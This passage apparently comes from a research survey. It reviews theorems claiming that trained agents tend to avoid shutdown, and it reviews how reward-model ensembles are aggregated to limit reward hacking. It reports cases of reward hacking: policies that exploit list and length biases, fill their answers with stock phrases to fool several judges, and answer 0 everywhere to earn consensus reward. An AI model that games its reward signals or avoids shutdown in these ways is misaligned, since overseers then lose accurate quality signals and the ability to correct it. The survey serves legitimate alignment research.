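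In these theorems, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever numbers we start with, it is true for at least half of the ways to assign them to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and a reward function gives these outcomes 10, 5 and 0 points. There are six ways to assign the three numbers. Dying is best in two of them, and surviving to eat one of the fruits is best in the other four.

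Turner and colleagues' main results concern symmetries between options. If the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way, then the first action, which leaves more options open, is optimal for most reward functions. A looser condition is enough for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. These agents tend not to end up in any given resting state when others are available, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is typically a resting state with no exit.

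It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the others. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that they don't yet understand when seeking power would take it away from others.

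### Does training pick reward functions evenly?

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and Tadepalli addressed the first issue by showing that a decision-making procedure only has to be retargetable. This means that for every setting under which it picks outcome A, there are n rearrangements of that setting under which it picks something in a set B. If these rearrangements never overlap, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. This result covers some procedures that are far from optimal, including choosing at random, but it still counts settings without accounting for how likely each one is.

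Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They call these the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

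Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new state where it can either shut down or continue to other states that it never visited in training. The training-compatible set leaves the rewards of all these states open, just as Alice's proxy leaves the value of lava open. If shutdown gives 10 points once and another state gives 1 point per visit, for a discounted total of 5, the agent does better to shut down. Swapping the two rewards gives shutdown 1 point and the other state a discounted total of 50, so the agent avoids shutdown, although its behaviour in training stays the same.

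If the agent can return to n states often enough, each goal that favours shutdown yields n different goals that don't. So at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%. More states qualify as the discount rate increases.

The proof requires that rewards are never negative. An agent that receives a negative reward at every step might do best by shutting down. The proof also requires that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. If developers train the agent on the shutdown decision, the theorem doesn't apply to that decision.

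The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. Turner, first author on both earlier papers, has since rejected this kind of reasoning. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he calls the two papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets having spent thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. The essay mainly criticises a similar argument about deceptive AI. Its central objection, borrowed from Belrose and Pope, is that the same logic implies neural networks should never generalise. If a network has learned its training data perfectly and faces ten new yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and only 11 get nine or more right. Counting would suggest about a 1% chance of doing that well, yet trained networks often do.

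This is a strong objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, which they list as one to relax. Swapping rewards between new states assumes that those rewards are unrelated to anything the agent has learned, but networks tend to treat new cases like similar old ones. The objection doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown, though, because an agent can generalise to the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did. Turner also sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Such systems are now common, and Turner agrees in a reply to a comment that intensive training of this kind could be dangerous.

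Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the theorems ignore the designers. Rearranging a good reward function produces many bad ones, but this shows only that designers need to use some judgement. Whether they will find it hard to choose well requires separate evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also argues that showing power is useful for a goal is far from showing that an agent would pursue it by any means. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. To support fears of catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is much more than avoiding shutdown.

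*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. Tarsney uses randomly generated goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, and finds that power is a convergent goal in this sense. But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing more about the agent's goals, so the result often can't be used to predict what an agent will do. It becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goals, so this comparison doesn't depend on how likely each goal is. Whether the agent would try to reach that position still depends on the risks and downsides of the attempt, and on whether it pursues goals as single-mindedly as Tarsney assumes.

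## How are the members' scores combined?

In the lava example, a planner that averaged over the candidate reward functions drove through the lava, and a planner that planned for the worst case went around it. Developers face the same choice when they use several reward models, because best-of-n and RLHF both need a single score for each response. Suppose three reward models score response A at 3, 3 and −1.5, and response B at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.1. The table shows how common aggregation rules combine these scores. The members' scores are r₁ to r_k, m is their mean, s² is their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and s is their standard deviation.

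| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Median | middle score | 3 | 1.2 |
| Minimum | lowest score | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | m − λs, with λ = 1 | −0.62 | 1.12 |
| Mean minus variance | m − λs², with λ = 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.20 |
| Conditional value at risk | mean of the worst two-thirds | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Covariance-based weights | w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k | 0.87 | 1.18 |

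The mean and median choose A, and the other rules choose B. The covariance-based figures assume that the first two members tend to make the same errors.

### Aligning the scores

The comparison only makes sense if the three models' scores are measured from the same baseline, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant each model adds to its scores for a prompt. If the third model adds 10 for this prompt, it scores A at 8.5 and B at 11.1. B's score is still 2.6 points higher, but the minimum across the models is now 3 for A and 1.2 for B, so ranking by the minimum puts A first. Ranking by the mean minus the standard deviation also switches to A. A's mean is still 0.3 points higher than B's, because the constant raises both means equally.

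With the extra training term that Eisenstein and colleagues use to fix the constant, each member minimises the average, over preference pairs, of

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) + η · ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²

where η is a small positive number. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Because of the second part, a pair with a gap of 2 ends up near 1 and −1 in every member. This works directly only on the training prompts, and members may still drift apart on very different ones. Models that learn from labels on individual responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", don't have this problem.

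Another fix is to subtract the score that the same model gives to a reference response. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses a refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference score is an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses.

They then combine models that measure different properties by adding up log σ(score − reference score). If the judgements are independent, this sum is the log probability that the response is good on every property. For example, one response might have a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another might have chances of 45% and 99%. Adding raw scores ranks them equally, but the new sum favours the first, which has an 81% chance of being good on both, compared with 45% for the second. The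 rule suits models that measure different properties, because with five near-copies of one model it would count the same judgement five times.

Members can also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put judges on a common scale by subtracting one constant per judge and dividing by another, both estimated on separate data. They warn that this does not automatically remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, so an evaluator may need to correct for those offsets as well.

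### Mean, median and minimum

The mean works well when members err in different directions, because their errors partly cancel. But Coste and colleagues point out that it isn't conservative. If the third model is right about A, A still gets the highest mean score, because the other two models overrate it by so much.

The median limits the damage from one member that is wildly wrong in either direction. For the same reason, a very low score from only one member has little effect, even if that score is correct. The third model could score A at −100 and the median would still be 3.

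Taking the minimum of the members' scores gives a bad response a low score if at least one member doesn't overrate it, and it requires no tuning. But a good response can be rejected because one member underrates it. Adding members can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a large ensemble of noisy models may reject many good responses.

The minimum is also the only one of these rules that doesn't need a probability, or at least a weight, for each member. Equal weights are an assumption too. Suppose we add an exact copy of the third model. The minimum doesn't change, but the mean falls to 0.75 for A and 1.175 for B, so B now scores higher under the mean, and also under the median. Equal weights are reasonable for five models that differ only in random seeds. They are harder to justify for a hand-picked set of judges, where the number of similar judges may just reflect which ones were available.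 Inverse reward design avoids this problem because its posterior supplies the probabilities.

### Penalising disagreement

Subtracting a multiple, λ, of the variance or standard deviation of the members' scores lowers the score of a response on which they disagree. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways to measure reward models' uncertainty, the variance across an ensemble is the most common measure. The standard deviation is easier to use, because doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. A λ that suits one ensemble's variance may be far too strict for an ensemble whose scores are on a larger scale.

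Both penalties also apply when one member's score is unusually high, which is why the variance planner in the previous section rejected the best route. The variance penalty can also push the combined score below every member's score. With λ = 1, A's combined score is −3, although the lowest score from any member is −1.5. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that no weighting of the members could produce such a low score.

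They derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. It imagines an adversary who shifts probability towards the members with low scores, but pays a price for moving away from the original probabilities. The resulting score is

−β · log( average over members of exp(−r/β) )

where β sets the price. If β is very large, the adversary can hardly shift anything and the score is the mean. As β approaches zero, it becomes the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly m − s²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). In the example, it chooses B when β is below about 8 and A when β is higher.

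Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the strength of the KL penalty in policy training, though they say the two need not be equal. This looks like a poor default. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in some of their training, and setting β to that value would make λ 50. The best value of λ in their best-of-n tests was 0.5. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error of the estimate at about 71% with five members.

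### Averaging the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction f of outcomes. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply it to a posterior over reward functions. For members with probabilities pᵢ, the formula is

CVaR = max over t of [ t − (1/f) · Σ pᵢ · max(0, t − rᵢ) ]

With three equally likely members, CVaR is the lowest score when f is one third, the mean of the two lowest scores when f is two thirds, and the ordinary mean when f is 1. In the example, B has the higher CVaR until f reaches about 82%, and A does above that.

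CVaR depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the members. If the third model has a probability of only 10%, the worst third of A averages 1.65 and the worst third of B averages 1.17, so A scores higher under CVaR, while B still scores higher under the minimum. Because CVaR depends on the few members in the tail, it is a good choice if the evaluator can say how plausible each member is, but a doubtful one if the probabilities are guesses.

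*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives another description of CVaR, in which an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/f. With f = 1/3, the adversary can at most triple a member's probability.

Brown and colleagues maximise a blend of the mean and CVaR, so the degree of caution can fit the task. A car that detects an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard. A mistake matters much less when a robot vacuum cleaner encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern, so avoiding the pattern completely would be excessive.

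Some work on language models uses CVaR for a different purpose. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a policy to maximise the average reward of its worst responses. This is meant to reduce occasional bad responses, but it doesn't protect against the reward model's errors if only one model scores the responses.

### Weights based on correlated errors

If two members tend to make the same errors, it makes sense to give each of them less weight. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the members' errors, which records how large each member's errors are and how strongly they move together. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are

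w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones. Suppose the three models' errors are equally large, those of the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third model's errors are unrelated to theirs. The first two then get weights of about 26% each and the third gets 47%. This is enough to switch the choice from A to B, because the two high scores for A are largely one opinion. The error variance falls only modestly, from 0.51 with equal weights to 0.47, if each member's own variance is 1.

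The formula can produce negative weights, which would let a policy raise its reward by lowering one member's score. Developers can prevent this by requiring every weight to be at least zero. Estimating Σ is a bigger difficulty, because it requires knowing the true quality of some responses. It is also unclear how much weighting the members improves on the plain mean. In a test on 120 maths prompts, Afrin and Shihab found no rule that chose clearly better responses than the mean did.

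No choice of weights can remove an error that all the members share equally. The weights add up to one, so the combined score contains the full error.

### An error that every member makes

If we add a bad response, C, that all three models score 2, its minimum is 2, compared with 1.1 for B. Its standard deviation is zero, so its mean minus the standard deviation is also 2, compared with 1.12 for B. Both cautious rules now select C, as do the mean, CVaR and the covariance-based weights. The median still selects A, but only because it is unaffected by the third model's low score for A.

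The cautious rules protect against A by reacting to disagreement, but the members all agree about C. Each gives it a score of 2, which is right if C's true quality is 2 and 3 points too high if its true quality is −1. A more elaborate formula couldn't distinguish these cases, because the scores are the same in both. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error that varies between responses. The evaluator needs further assumptions or outside evidence, such as from a person reading C or a program checking its answer.

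### Averaging the models instead of their scores

Running five reward models on every response costs about five times as much as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models themselves. They train M reward models with learned parameters φ₁ to φ_M, and build one new model with parameters

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging the weights of different neural networks wouldn't normally work, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them position by position would mix unrelated units. But if all the models start from the same pretrained model, fine-tuning usually leaves their weights close enough to average. In tests on pairs of such reward models, the averaged model's accuracy was at least the mean of the two models' accuracies. Ramé and colleagues note that weight averaging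 fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they share the same random starting values.

The experiments used text summarisation. A policy trained with an average of six reward models beat a policy trained with the best single one in 79.4% of comparisons. PaLM-L, the language model that judged the comparisons, had also supplied the preference labels for training the reward models, so the result shows better agreement with PaLM-L, which may not mean better summaries.

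Averaging the reward models' parameters saves computation and can also give better results than averaging their scores. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the parameter-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores, and it was more accurate on summaries from new sources. They explain this with a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging scores weights the feature in proportion to p, while averaging parameters weights it in proportion to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts about 20 times as much as one that 20% learn when parameters are averaged, compared with 4.5 times when scores are averaged. This suppresses the quirks of individual runs but preserves any bias that all the runs learn. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies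 on summary length, the averaged model probably will too.

The shared start also limits how different the members can be. Ramé and colleagues vary the data order, the learning rate and other training settings, and they start some runs from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning. Unlike an ensemble that averages scores, their method can't combine models with different pretraining or architectures. The weight-averaged model also produces only one score, so it can't use disagreement between members as a warning.

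### A compromise between average and worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that training on the worst case alone is too cautious and depends too heavily on which members are in the set. They maximise a blend instead:

J = λ · J_nominal + (1 − λ) · J_worst

J_nominal is the policy's expected reward under a best-guess reward function, and J_worst is its lowest expected reward under any member of the ensemble. If the first model in the example is the best guess, A has the highest blended score once λ exceeds about 0.59. If the third model is the best guess, B has the highest blended score for every λ.

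Yan and colleagues' ensemble members are five small output layers, or heads, on top of one shared language model. Each head learns from a different random fifth of the data and outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The system draws the head's score at random from the distribution these define. It takes its best guess for each response from the head with the smallest standard deviation, which Yan and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence. But the training loss always pushes the standard deviation down, so a small value may show only that the head has trained on many similar responses, not that it is right.

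Yan and colleagues used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. After 800 training steps, λ = 0.4 beat λ = 1, which uses the best guess alone, by about 1.1 percentage points on average over the 15 benchmarks that measure accuracy. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy was 36.2% with λ = 0.4 and 31.5% with λ = 1. But λ = 0, the pure worst case, also beat λ = 1 by about 1.0 points on average. So almost all of the gain came from using the minimum, and these results give little sign that the pure worst case was too cautious.

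The five heads are also less independent than you might expect from their separate data, because they all learn to match targets that Yan and colleagues calculate from a single ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. If that model scores a response like C too high, all five heads will tend to do the same, so the worst-case score will tend to be too high as well.

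## Do ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking?

Ensembles of reward models usually reduce reward hacking, but they don't prevent it. In most experiments, a policy does better when several reward models score its responses than when only one does. But policies find kinds of responses that all or most of the reward models overrate, and averaging the scores or taking the lowest does little to correct this.

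To detect reward hacking, researchers need a measure of quality other than the reward the policy is maximising. Having people rate every response is expensive, so most of the studies below use another model instead. If that model shares the ensemble's errors, a successful hack looks like an improvement.

### A test with a synthetic human

The first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models, by Coste and colleagues, used a setup from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It labelled the better response in pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and Coste and colleagues trained much smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on these labels. The gold model also scored the final responses, so it served as the ground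 truth for both training and evaluation. To imitate the frequent disagreement among human annotators, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the pairs in one version of the experiment.

For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. With the noisy labels, the gold score of the chosen response eventually fell as n grew, both for a typical single reward model and for the mean of five. It didn't fall when they took the lowest of the five scores or subtracted half the variance from the mean. They base their claim that cautious aggregation "practically eliminates" overoptimization for best-of-n on this result.

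They also report that ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and by about 75% with it. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, so the win rates are more informative. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the gold model scored the response with the highest minimum score across the ensemble above a single model's choice on 58.3% of prompts. Choosing by the mean score instead gave a win rate of 57.8%. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, the win rates were higher, at 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty.

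Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing quality. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the policy considerably worse.

In these experiments, when the policy trained on the five members' mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold during training. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was apparently hacking the reward by finding responses that some members overrated and others didn't, and an ensemble can catch this kind of error because its members disagree. Picking one good reward model in advance would also have been hard, because the member with the worst validation loss didn't suffer from overoptimization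 in best-of-n, while some members with lower losses did.

A high gold score doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The sample answers from the cautious ensembles are much less repetitive, but they put the airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters can't be expected to have much factual knowledge, but these answers show how much a finding of "no overoptimization" depends on which errors the gold model penalizes.

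### Members with different pretraining

The five members in that study all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this made them too similar, so they pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

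The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising news articles accurately. The reward models for the first two were trained on human preferences, and those for the third were trained on individual labels of whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data but often chose different summaries. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit preferences averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they didn't.

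The models' scores for the summaries they picked were also too high. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, its score for that summary was 2.21 points above its average. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when measured by models with a different pretraining. So varying only the fine-tuning seed in an ensemble exposes less than half as much of the inflation as varying the pretraining seed. These figures don't include any inflation common to all 25 models.

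The next table shows how this affected best-of-64 summaries. Each ensemble has five members and uses their mean score. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which a larger T5 reward model scores the chosen summary above one from the original policy.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
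| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining helped about twice as much as varying only the fine-tuning, or slightly more. The pattern was weaker for helpful dialogue, where the win rates at the largest size were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6% when choosing the best of 32 responses.

A bigger reward model may also be an alternative to an ensemble. In the table, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining has 3.85 billion parameters in total and a win rate of 85.0%. One 3-billion-parameter model does just as well, at 85.3%. Combining the two approaches raises the win rate to 90.0% (bottom row), but a developer with a fixed budget might gain as much from a bigger model as from a diverse ensemble.

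Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point than best-of-n did, and the differences between single reward models and the two kinds of ensemble became larger. For helpful dialogue with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. When they weakened the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025, the policy's score from the larger T5 model fell from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds.

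At the largest size, the T5 evaluator recorded little or no decline. But it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, to compare responses. Ensembles still beat single models by this measure, but win rates fell as the policies moved further from their starting point, which showed that the T5 evaluator had missed some of the hacking.

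### Hacks that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at the trained policies' responses and found five ways in which they had drifted far from anything in the preference data. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds didn't prevent any of the five.

In helpful dialogue, about 50% of the policy's responses were lists after training against the ensemble, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contain a factual error.

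The share of lists rose to about 50% for policies trained separately on three of the ensemble's five members, and it rose just as much for the policy trained on the whole ensemble. This analysis used the mean of the members' scores, so a majority that favored lists may have been enough to cause the hack. Using the lowest score might have prevented it if either of the other two members penalized lists, but the results don't show whether either did. Using the lowest score probably wouldn't have prevented the missing numbers, because the policies trained on each of the five members all left them out.

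Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by distance from the training data. Ensembles tend to express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in that data, but far from the data, the members may all extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, as they did in this study. Every member can learn that longer is better, and the data may contain no summaries that are twice as long and clearly worse. A policy that doubles the length then gets a high score from each member, and the developer sees little disagreement that would signal a problem.

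The bias towards lists is harder to explain, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Checking the preference data for this bias would not have revealed it. The ensemble members' bias may have come from pretraining or from some other feature that tends to accompany lists.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Both studies, from 2023, found that ensembles beat single models. One reported that they practically eliminated overoptimization, while the other concluded that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. The choice of ensemble members can't explain this difference, since the second study's ensembles were more diverse.

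The source of the preferences is a better explanation. In the synthetic setup, the reward models failed mainly because they were small, had limited data and learned from noisy labels. Label noise has no pattern to generalise from, so its effects on new responses can easily differ between seeds. Human preference data also contains systematic tendencies, such as a slight preference for length, which every ensemble member can learn and exaggerate. If the gold model had such a tendency, it would have counted as part of the true reward, and a policy that exploited it would have looked better.

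This may also be why the studies disagree about aggregation. With 25% of the labels wrong, the mean failed and the cautious rules worked. On real preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, which fits the idea that they help when the members are noisy. Hahami and colleagues point out that the minimum discards every score but one, which does more harm when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated.

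The studies also applied different amounts of optimization pressure. Coste and colleagues mostly stopped after 3,000 training steps, though with a small KL penalty their results held up through 10,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, roughly until each policy stopped improving. They also read the outputs and counted lists, although nothing in the reward scores would have indicated a need to do so.

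The results are compatible. The synthetic experiment shows that ensembles deal well with errors that vary between members, and the experiment on human preferences shows that real reward models also share some errors.

### Judges from different developers

A natural response is to choose ensemble members that differ more. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this with prompted judges instead of trained reward models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on GSM8K, the school maths problems from the previous section. After each solution, they asked a judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. The judge didn't see the right answer.

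At first, with the policy acting as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching that of a policy trained on the true answers. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with stock phrases declaring that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that this exploits a tendency of the judge to output "yes".

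They then replaced the single judge with four: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, which come from three other developers. The reward became smoother, but it still rose while accuracy fell, because the policy found templates that most of the judges endorsed.

The average was already quite strict, so it is probably not to blame. The reward was the mean of the judges' log probabilities, which heavily penalizes a low probability from any one judge. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 29%. A plain average of the probabilities would be 68%. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to get a "Yes" from every judge.

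A small amount of outside evidence did help. Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single judge and gave it the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, which kept accuracy stable. With 1% of the prompts, accuracy declined only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may be part of the reason so little was enough. Raising the judge's confidence in an answer from 90% to 99% increases the reward by about 0.1, while an answer given a 0.1% chance of being correct scores about −6.9, so one such rejection can cancel dozens of small gains from persuasive phrasing.

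This is one experiment on small models and easy maths, and stronger judges might be harder to fool. It's still the most direct evidence here against relying on diversity alone, since the judges came from four developers and the policy still fooled them together. It also suggests spending a limited budget on correct answers for a small share of the prompts. For maths problems, answers for one prompt in a hundred are cheap to get, but for open-ended questions somebody would have to establish what a good answer is.

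Agreement is an even worse reward when all the votes come from the policy being trained. In some training methods, the model answers each problem several times, and an answer earns full reward if it matches the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that trained this way on science problems and ended up answering 0 to every problem. In one case, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but then gave 0 as its final answer, and it got full reward because all its attempts agreed.

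### What a convergence theorem assumes

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that a policy trained on the average of an ensemble of n reward models approaches the policy that the true reward would produce, at a rate of 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of models therefore halves the bound on the remaining loss.

The theorem covers the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength β. Let r* be the true reward, and let σ be the typical error of one reward model (the square root of its average squared error on the original policy's responses). The proof first shows that two similar reward functions lead to policies of similar quality. It then shows that averaging n independent errors shrinks the typical error from σ to σ/√n. Together these steps give

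expected loss of true reward ≤ (W/β) · s · σ/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the true reward across the original policy's responses, and W is a limit on how many times more probable training can make any response.

The theorem needs three assumptions about the members. Their scores must be bounded, they must be independent draws from the same distribution, and the average of that distribution must be exactly r*. The last of these rules out shared errors. To see this, write each member's score as

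rᵢ = r* + c + uᵢ

where c is an error that all the members make and uᵢ is specific to member i. The average squared error of the ensemble is then the average of c² plus 1/n times the average of uᵢ². If both parts equal 1, a single model has a squared error of 2, five models have 1.2 and twenty have 1.05. No number of models gets below 1. The theorem avoids this only by assuming that c is zero.

Ensemble members that differ only in their random seed satisfy the independence assumption, in the sense that each is a fresh draw from the same training procedure. But as members are added, their average approaches the average reward model the procedure produces, which may differ from the true reward. The same proof then shows that the ensemble's policy approaches the policy this average reward would produce. If the procedure tends to overrate lists, adding members makes it more certain that the policy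 will write lists. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave systematic bias to future work.

Their paper also gives an example of how such a bias can arise. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers with other helpful answers, and refusals with other refusals, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. A reward model can then add a point to every helpful answer and subtract a point from every refusal without changing its fit to the data. Yet with β = 0.5, this shift multiplies the odds of a helpful answer over a refusal by about 55. Members of an ensemble might score helpful answers relative to refusals differently, and the developer could notice the disagreement. If their shared pretraining gives them all the same bias, the developer can't detect it from their scores.

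Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is too loose to be very informative for five reward models. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the general limit on W can be as high as e²⁰, or about 485 million, while the loss can't exceed 2. The theorem also applies to the best possible policy for each reward, which training may not reach. In the paper's safety experiment, the largest possible gain in reward was 2.76. Best-of-n achieved 2.72, but the best runs of PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, achieved only about 2.1.

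### Merging the members into one model

Running several reward models throughout training takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes the amount as prohibitive for large models and instead trains a single reward model to estimate its own uncertainty. Another option, similar to averaging the parameters of separate reward models, is to build diversity into the model during training and then remove the extra parts.

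In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) make eight copies of a language model's feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each word separately. One copy, or expert, is always active and contributes 75% of the layer's output. For each word, a router selects two, four or six of the other seven experts to supply the rest. After training the model on human preferences, Fu and Xue merge all eight experts into one set of layers by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The always-active expert keeps its 75% weight in this average, and they fit the other experts' weights to 1,000 preference pairs from the training data.

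The resulting model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. With the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, it scored a batch of 32 responses in 382 milliseconds, compared with 1,544 milliseconds for an ensemble of four. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single model and four for the ensemble.

The results for response quality are more mixed. Fu and Xue trained policies on each kind of reward and had GPT-4.1 nano compare their responses. The table shows the results for the merged model whose router selected six experts.

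| The merged model's policy against | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Policy trained on the mean of four | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Policy trained on the minimum of four | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Policy trained with a variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

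The merged model clearly beats a single reward model, but its advantage over the mean of four is small. The version with four selected experts did worse than the mean, losing 17.1% of the time and winning 11.8%. The single reward model was also a weak baseline. It agreed with human preferences about helpfulness only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the merged model agreed 57.6% of the time. Both are poor compared with Eisenstein and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter reward models, which reached about 69% on a similar dialogue task.

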